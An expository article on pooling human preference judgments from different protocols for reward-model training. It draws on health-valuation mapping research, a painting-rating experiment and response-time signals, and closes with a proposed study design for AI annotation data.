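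If people who see no difference between two answers are forced to choose, they may pick at random. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that a reward model trained on such choices misjudges how strong preferences are. On average, random picks have the same effect as counting each tie as half a win for each answer, which makes preferences look too weak. Deleting ties can make them look too strong, so a dataset that mixes forced choices with comparisons stripped of ties could contain both errors.

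The number of pairs that a developer extracts from each answer matters as well.

| One annotator's answer | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Forced choice between two outputs | 1 |
| Best of four | 3 |
| Best and worst of four | 5 |
| Full ranking of four | 6 |
| Full ranking of nine | 36 |

If every pair counts equally, a person who ranks nine outputs has as much influence as 36 people who each make one forced choice. An output's average win rate also depends on which opponents it faced. In simulations where strong items mostly faced other strong items, *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (2025) found that ranking by average win rate performed poorly because it reflected success against those particular opponents. Bradley-Terry scores adjust for opponents' strength, but the adjustment is only as good as the model's fit.

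When protocols disagree, the weight given to each can decide the winner. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) built comparisons from separate helpfulness ratings, which makes it easy to add ratings to other comparison data. Suppose 100 people rate two answers, Plain and Lively. Of these, 42 rate Plain higher, 18 rate Lively higher and 40 rate them equal. Another 100 people make a forced choice, and 65 choose Lively. If the developer deletes the ties and counts every remaining vote equally, Lively wins by 83 to 77. If the two protocols count equally, Plain wins, because its win rates of 70% in the ratings and 35% in the forced choices average 52.5%.

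Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a real mixture, Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In one half, annotators chose the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half they chose the more harmless one. The team trained a reward model on each half and one on both, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
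|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model trained on both halves had no information about which question each annotator had answered, so the balance between helpfulness and safety depended partly on the amount of each kind of data. The team also trained models that predict a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% for the mixture. A developer can use a drop like this as a sign that a dataset combines conflicting questions, even if nobody recorded which question each annotator answered. Another version, which scored each response by the low end of its predicted range, gave the harmful answer the higher score for only 13.4%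 of jailbreaks, with 66.2% accuracy in judging helpfulness.

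## Can answers from one protocol be converted to another's scale?

Pooling answers from different protocols would be safer if developers could convert each answer into the one people would have given under another protocol. Health economists have tried this for decades, mostly to predict from quick ratings how people would answer gamble questions, which are slow and demanding.

### Fitting a curve

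The simplest way is to have the same people value some health states by both methods and fit a curve to their answers. If both scales run from 0 for dead to 1 for full health, the curve has to leave those two points where they are. The traditional choice is a power curve:

$$\text{gamble value}=(\text{rating})^{b}$$

With *b* at 0.5, a rating of 0.36 becomes a gamble value of 0.60, and a rating of 0.64 becomes 0.80.

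Researchers originally hoped one exponent would work in every study, but they didn't find one. McCabe and Stevens (2004), in *Visual Analogue Scales*, point out that many other curves pass through the same two points and sometimes fit better than the power curve. Stevens, McCabe and Brazier (2006), in *Mapping between Visual Analogue Scale and Standard Gamble data*, compared several curves on British data. A cubic curve missed the gamble values by 0.025 on average, and the power curve missed them by 0.135. The power curve's average error is larger than many of the gaps between methods that such curves are meant to remove. Its root-mean-square error was also 0.135. The two measures match only when all the errors are about the same size, so the errors probably came from the curve's shape and not only from scatter in the data.

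Even a conversion that fits well may apply only to the protocols in the study. Dolan and Sutton (1997), in *Mapping visual analogue scale health state valuations onto standard gamble*, fitted curves to individual answers from the general public. They used Tobit regression, which allows for answers that pile up at the end of a scale. Some people did the gamble or trade-off with boards and cards, and others used a booklet. The curves differed more between boards and booklets than between gambles and trade-offs. With boards, trade-off values were higher than ratings for mild states and lower for severe ones, while gamble values stayed close to ratings over a wide range. With booklets, both methods gave higher values than ratings, especially for severe states. The same rating therefore converts to different trade-off values depending on the materials.

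Ratings also depend on what else is on the page, as Bleichrodt and Johannesson found. The range-frequency model describes a rating as a mixture of an option's own value *v* and its rank:

$$\text{rating}=w\,v+(1-w)\times(\text{share of the other options that are worse})$$

Their students' average rating of one painful state fell from 0.71 to 0.62 when the share of states worse than it fell from 3/5 to 2/5. If *w* is 0.55, both ratings imply the same value, 0.80, which is closer than either rating to the students' gamble values for that state. Two ratings can't test the model, though, because they are just enough to solve for its two unknowns, *w* and the state's value.

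Robinson, Loomes and Jones-Lee, in *Visual analogue scales, standard gambles, and relative risk aversion*, collected data for a proper test. According to McCabe and Stevens, the corrected ratings behaved like a consistent measure of value, but a power curve still described their relation to gambles poorly. They also report that no published set of health values based on a power curve had used ratings corrected in this way. They conclude that ratings are easy to collect but so hard to convert that health economists should stop using them to produce health values.

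A curve that converts average answers well can still predict individuals' answers poorly. In Krabbe and colleagues' data, average ratings and average gamble values were closely correlated, but the correlation for individual students was at most 0.25. With a correlation of 0.25, someone whose rating is one standard deviation above the average gets a predicted gamble value only a quarter of a standard deviation above it. Converting that prediction back gives a rating one-sixteenth of a standard deviation above the average, so most of the person's difference from the average is lost.

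### One value behind several methods

Instead of converting ratings directly into gamble values, researchers can assume that a single value lies behind both and give each method its own response function. Joshua Salomon and Christopher Murray proposed a multi-method approach of this kind for health values in 2004. A simple version might have one extra parameter for each method:

$$\text{rating}=v^{a},\qquad \text{gamble}=v^{g},\qquad \frac{1-e^{-rt}}{1-e^{-10r}}=v$$

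Here *a* describes how people use the rating line, *g* describes their attitude to risk, *t* is the number of healthy years that seem as good as ten years in the health state, and *r* is the yearly rate at which later years lose value.

Conversion is difficult because different underlying values can produce the same answers. Suppose people rate two health states 0.36 and 0.64 and give them gamble values of 0.60 and 0.80. The ratings could be the true values and the gamble values their square roots, or the gamble values could be the true values and the ratings their squares. Both accounts fit every answer, but they imply different gaps between the states. If the gamble values are true, moving from the worse state to the better one is worth as much as moving from the better one to full health (0.20 each). If the ratings are true, the second move is worth more (0.36 compared with 0.28).

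Adding more people and methods doesn't solve this by itself. If every response function can be any rising curve, the answers determine only the order of the states. To get an interval scale, a researcher has to assume the shape of at least one response function or measure it separately. In the equations above, the trade-off determines more than the order only because its formula assumes that later years lose value at a constant rate.

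### Interval values from rankings

*Reconsidering the use of rankings in the valuation of health states* (Salomon, 2003) uses a British survey in which 3,395 people each ranked 13 health states, drawn from a set of 42, along with being unconscious and immediate death. The same people later valued the 13 states by time trade-off. Salomon assumed that each person's view of a state is its average value plus random error, and chose a distribution for that error that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula for any two states.

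The model treats a full ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best health state, then the best of those left, and so on. The more people agree on which of two states is better, the further apart the states' values are. Salomon also assumed that each health problem lowers a state's average value by a fixed amount, with an extra penalty if any problem is severe.

Rankings don't supply a unit or a zero point, so he set full health to 1 and tried three ways of fixing the rest of the scale. The table compares the results with the average trade-off values for the 42 states. The last column shows agreement in level as well as pattern.

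| What fixes the scale | Correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Worst state set to its trade-off value, −0.54 | 0.985 | 0.974 |
| Worst state set to 0 | 0.985 | 0.572 |
| Death set to 0 | 0.984 | 0.595 |

The rankings, combined with one number from the trade-offs, reproduced the other trade-off values almost as well as a model fitted to the trade-offs themselves, which scored 0.993. This is good evidence that we can use disagreement between people to estimate how much better one option is than another, as well as which is better, at least for health states described on the same five dimensions.

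An anchor can link two protocols only if people value it the same way under both. Death was a poor anchor because people placed it differently in the two tasks. Of these people, 82% placed death higher relative to the other states in the trade-offs than in the rankings. Based on average answers, 16 states were worse than death in the trade-offs, but only one was in the rankings.

Apart from death, noise explains much of the difference between the two tasks. About ten weeks later, 211 people repeated the interview. The average reliability was 0.90 for their rankings and 0.78 for the rankings implied by their trade-offs. If the errors were independent, noise alone would limit the average correlation between the two tasks to about 0.84 (the square root of 0.90 × 0.78). The observed average was 0.78.

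The method works for populations but not for individuals. Its typical error in predicting one person's trade-off value was 0.503, about half the distance from dead to full health. The model built from trade-offs was only slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.496.

### Measuring the biases separately

Other researchers have measured the response functions by asking additional questions. For example, if someone's answers show that later years lose value for them at 5% a year, the formula above raises their raw trade-off value from 0.5 to 0.56.

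*A comparison of standard gamble, time trade-off, and adjusted time trade-off scores* (2000) supports adjusting time trade-off scores in this way when people don't value all years equally. But its data contradicted the assumption in earlier adjustments that people's attitude to risk stays proportionally the same for short and long lives, so an adjustment can be justified in principle and still use the wrong formula.

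Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured loss aversion, probability weighting and the value of additional years instead of choosing a formula in advance, then corrected gamble and trade-off values for all three. The two methods gave significantly different values for three health states before the correction and for none afterwards. This is encouraging, but corrections based on noisy measurements also make the values noisier, so any remaining difference is harder to detect. The two corrected methods could also share an unmeasured error.

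Measuring each person's biases takes extra time, but it can be done with the general public as well as with students. In *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* (Lipman, Attema and Versteegh, 2022), 150 members of the public valued six health states in digital interviews and then answered the additional questions used to measure their biases. For AI data, a developer could measure each annotator's leniency by having all annotators rate the same set of answers, and could measure the advantage an answer gets from appearing second by showing some pairs in both orders.

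### When the weights change

All these corrections assume that people value the same things under both protocols and only report them differently. If the protocol changes how much weight people give each attribute, no curve can convert the answers. In the leap-year example, lowering the weight on accuracy from 75% to 60% put Lively ahead of Plain. A conversion would have to reverse the order of those two answers while leaving other pairs as they were. That would require separate information about each answer's accuracy and liveliness, which a single overall score doesn't contain.

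Salomon's results show signs of this problem. The four states with the largest errors all included extreme pain. One of them, extreme pain with no other problem, had a value of 0.46 predicted from the rankings but an average trade-off value of 0.20. Eleven states included extreme pain, not counting the worst state, whose value he had fixed. The predicted values were too high for all eleven, by 0.04 to 0.26. Pain seems to have counted for more when people traded years of life than when they sorted cards. A change in its weight can't be the whole explanation, though, because it would have produced errors of similar size for all eleven states.

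Interviews support the idea that people think differently in different tasks. *Valuing health states using VAS and TTO*, by Robinson, Dolan and Williams, reports interviews with 43 people who had both rated health states and valued them by trade-off in a national study. The interviewees seemed to have considered more factors in the trade-offs, including how long a state would last and what they would have to sacrifice.

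### Tying comparisons to rated examples

Comparisons have no natural unit, so developers who want scores on a familiar scale can use a few rated items as anchors. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* tested this on 150 Chinese paintings. The paintings are not AI outputs, but the study is relevant because few studies of any kind have had the same experts both rate and compare the same items.

Fifteen specialists took part, five for each of three categories: flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. They scored each painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, color, composition, mood and overall quality, which produced 3,750 ratings. After two days of rest, they compared pairs of paintings on the same five qualities, with ties allowed. The researchers used 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category and collected 45,900 comparisons.

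To measure agreement, the team turned each expert's comparisons and ratings into separate rankings. Kendall's *W*, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. Comparisons also separated paintings from high, medium and low quality groups 92% of the time, compared with 86% for ratings.

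Experts used the rating scale differently, even though they could consult example paintings for each score. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this variation reflects differences in the paintings, because each expert saw only one category. Experts also varied in how often they declared a tie when comparing paintings, from 0% to 26%.

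Comparisons had the advantage, but they took about 108 hours of expert time in total, while ratings took about 7. The table shows the time smaller panels would need, calculated from those totals, and how closely each panel's ranking matched that of all five experts under the same protocol.

| Panel | Expert time | Correlation with all five experts |
|---|---|---|
| One expert, ratings | 28 minutes | 0.791 |
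| Three experts, ratings | 1.4 hours | 0.910 |
| One expert, comparisons | 7.2 hours | 0.860 |
| Three experts, comparisons | 21.6 hours | 0.947 |

Comparisons do give a more stable ranking per expert, as the researchers conclude, but ratings look better per hour. Three experts who rated the paintings agreed more closely with their full panel than one expert who compared them, and took a fifth of the time. The correlations slightly overstate the three-expert panels' agreement, since each panel includes three of the five experts it is tested against.

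The paper says that control experiments with equal numbers of judgments still favored comparisons. But the appendices it cites compare agreement on the same pairs and test smaller panels, and in both cases the rankings from ratings still use far fewer judgments.

For the anchors, the team chose up to two paintings at each of the scores 2, 3 and 4, picking those whose ratings the experts agreed on most. It then calculated scores from the comparisons in two ways. One was Elo, a method from chess that raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's after each comparison. The other was the Davidson model, which allows ties. Both methods pulled the anchors toward their rated values during the calculation. A final formula put every painting on the 1–5 scale:

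$$\text{score}=1+\frac{4}{1+e^{-(aq+b)}}$$

Here *q* is the painting's score from the comparisons, and the anchors determine *a* and *b*.

| | With anchors | Without anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the two methods | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Average difference in score | 0.157 | 0.282 |
| Groups with similar score distributions | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

The two methods ranked the paintings almost identically with or without anchors, so the divergence the paper describes without anchors applies only to their scales. The smaller difference with anchors doesn't show that the scores are correct, because the researchers pulled both methods' scores toward the same targets. A better test would leave some paintings that raters agreed on out of the anchors and check whether the converted scores predicted those paintings' ratings.

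A related experiment suggests that a developer might need about 10 anchors. Researchers had an AI model compare unlabeled paintings and trained a scoring model on the results. Using 5 anchors instead of 10 hardly changed how well the trained model ranked paintings (0.698 compared with 0.696), but its linear correlation with the target scores fell from 0.695 to 0.565. Using 15 anchors instead of 10 brought little further gain.

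### Recovering strength from other signals

Anchors set the scale as a whole, but a choice between two answers doesn't record how strong the preference was. Response times and agreement between annotators might indicate its strength, since people often choose faster when they have a strong preference, and annotators are more likely to agree on an obvious winner. *ResponseRank* uses such signals without assuming a formula that converts response time into preference strength. It uses only the order of response times within a group, such as one annotator's choices.

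Suppose an annotator made one choice quickly and another slowly. Let *s₁* and *s₂* be the reward model's score gaps between winner and loser for the fast and slow choices. Training increases

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

The 1 in the formula stands for an imaginary pair with no gap, which rewards the model for scoring each winner above its loser. With a gap of 2 for the fast choice and 1 for the slow one, the formula gives 0.49. Swapping the gaps lowers this to 0.22, so training favors a larger gap for the fast choice. With only one choice in the group, the formula becomes ordinary Bradley-Terry.

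In simulations where response times reflected strength of preference, the method matched Bradley-Terry's results with 61–83% as much data. It did less well on real data, when the researchers trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of chatbot answers, and tested them on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

| Signal of strength | Result compared with Bradley-Terry |
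|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points higher |
| Annotator's own label, "slight" or "clear" | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Response time | No benefit |

Response times may have failed as a signal because they included the time annotators spent explaining their choices and filling in other fields. Simpler forms might give better results. Agreement between annotators was the most useful signal, but it requires several people to judge every pair. It also measures how widely people share a preference rather than how strongly they hold it.

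### A design for AI data

To convert judgments between protocols, a developer needs a set of outputs that the same people have judged under every protocol. Suppose the main dataset has 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with each pair judged by three people. If reading an answer takes a minute and annotators earn $25 an hour, the judging takes 1,000 hours and costs $25,000. The table describes an additional study with 40 of the annotators and three protocols: separate ratings, comparisons with ties, and forced choices.

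| Element | What it identifies | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 400 pairs, three people each, every person using all three protocols | How answers under one protocol relate to the same person's answers under another | 120 hours |
| 100 of those pairs repeated under every protocol | How much disagreement is random error | 30 hours |
| 20 anchor answers rated by all 40 people | Differences in leniency, and drift between batches | 13 hours |
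| Ties kept as a separate answer | How large a difference people treat as none | No annotation, but a training formula that allows ties |
| Protocol recorded with each answer | Which response function applies | A few columns in the file |

The total is about 163 hours, or $4,100, which adds 16% to the budget. The repeats are enough to estimate each protocol's error but not each annotator's, because each annotator would see only seven or eight repeated pairs.

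Annotators should use the protocols several days apart, and different people should start with different protocols. In the painting study, everyone rated the paintings before comparing them, so familiarity with the paintings may have helped the comparisons. The anchors should range from poor to excellent and appear in both the ratings and some of the 400 pairs, because otherwise they can't connect the two scales. Researchers should record the exact wording, the order of the answers, whether people saw one answer or two, and how long they took.

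To detect a change in attribute weights, the study needs many pairs that set one quality against another, for example by adding an error to the livelier answer. The developer can then fit one model with the same weights for every protocol and another with separate weights, and test both on pairs left out of the fitting. If separate weights predict clearly better, a curve won't be enough to convert between protocols. The developer would have to include each answer's qualities in the conversion model or keep the datasets separate.

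The repeated pairs show how well any conversion could do, because people's consistency on repeats limits how often two protocols can agree. If forced choices match on 80% of repeats and the winners implied by ratings match on 70%, even a perfect conversion from one person's ratings could predict only about 74% of that person's choices, assuming independent errors. A conversion curve that predicts 73% is therefore close to the limit, while one that predicts 60% has a gap that more ratings of the same kind may not close.
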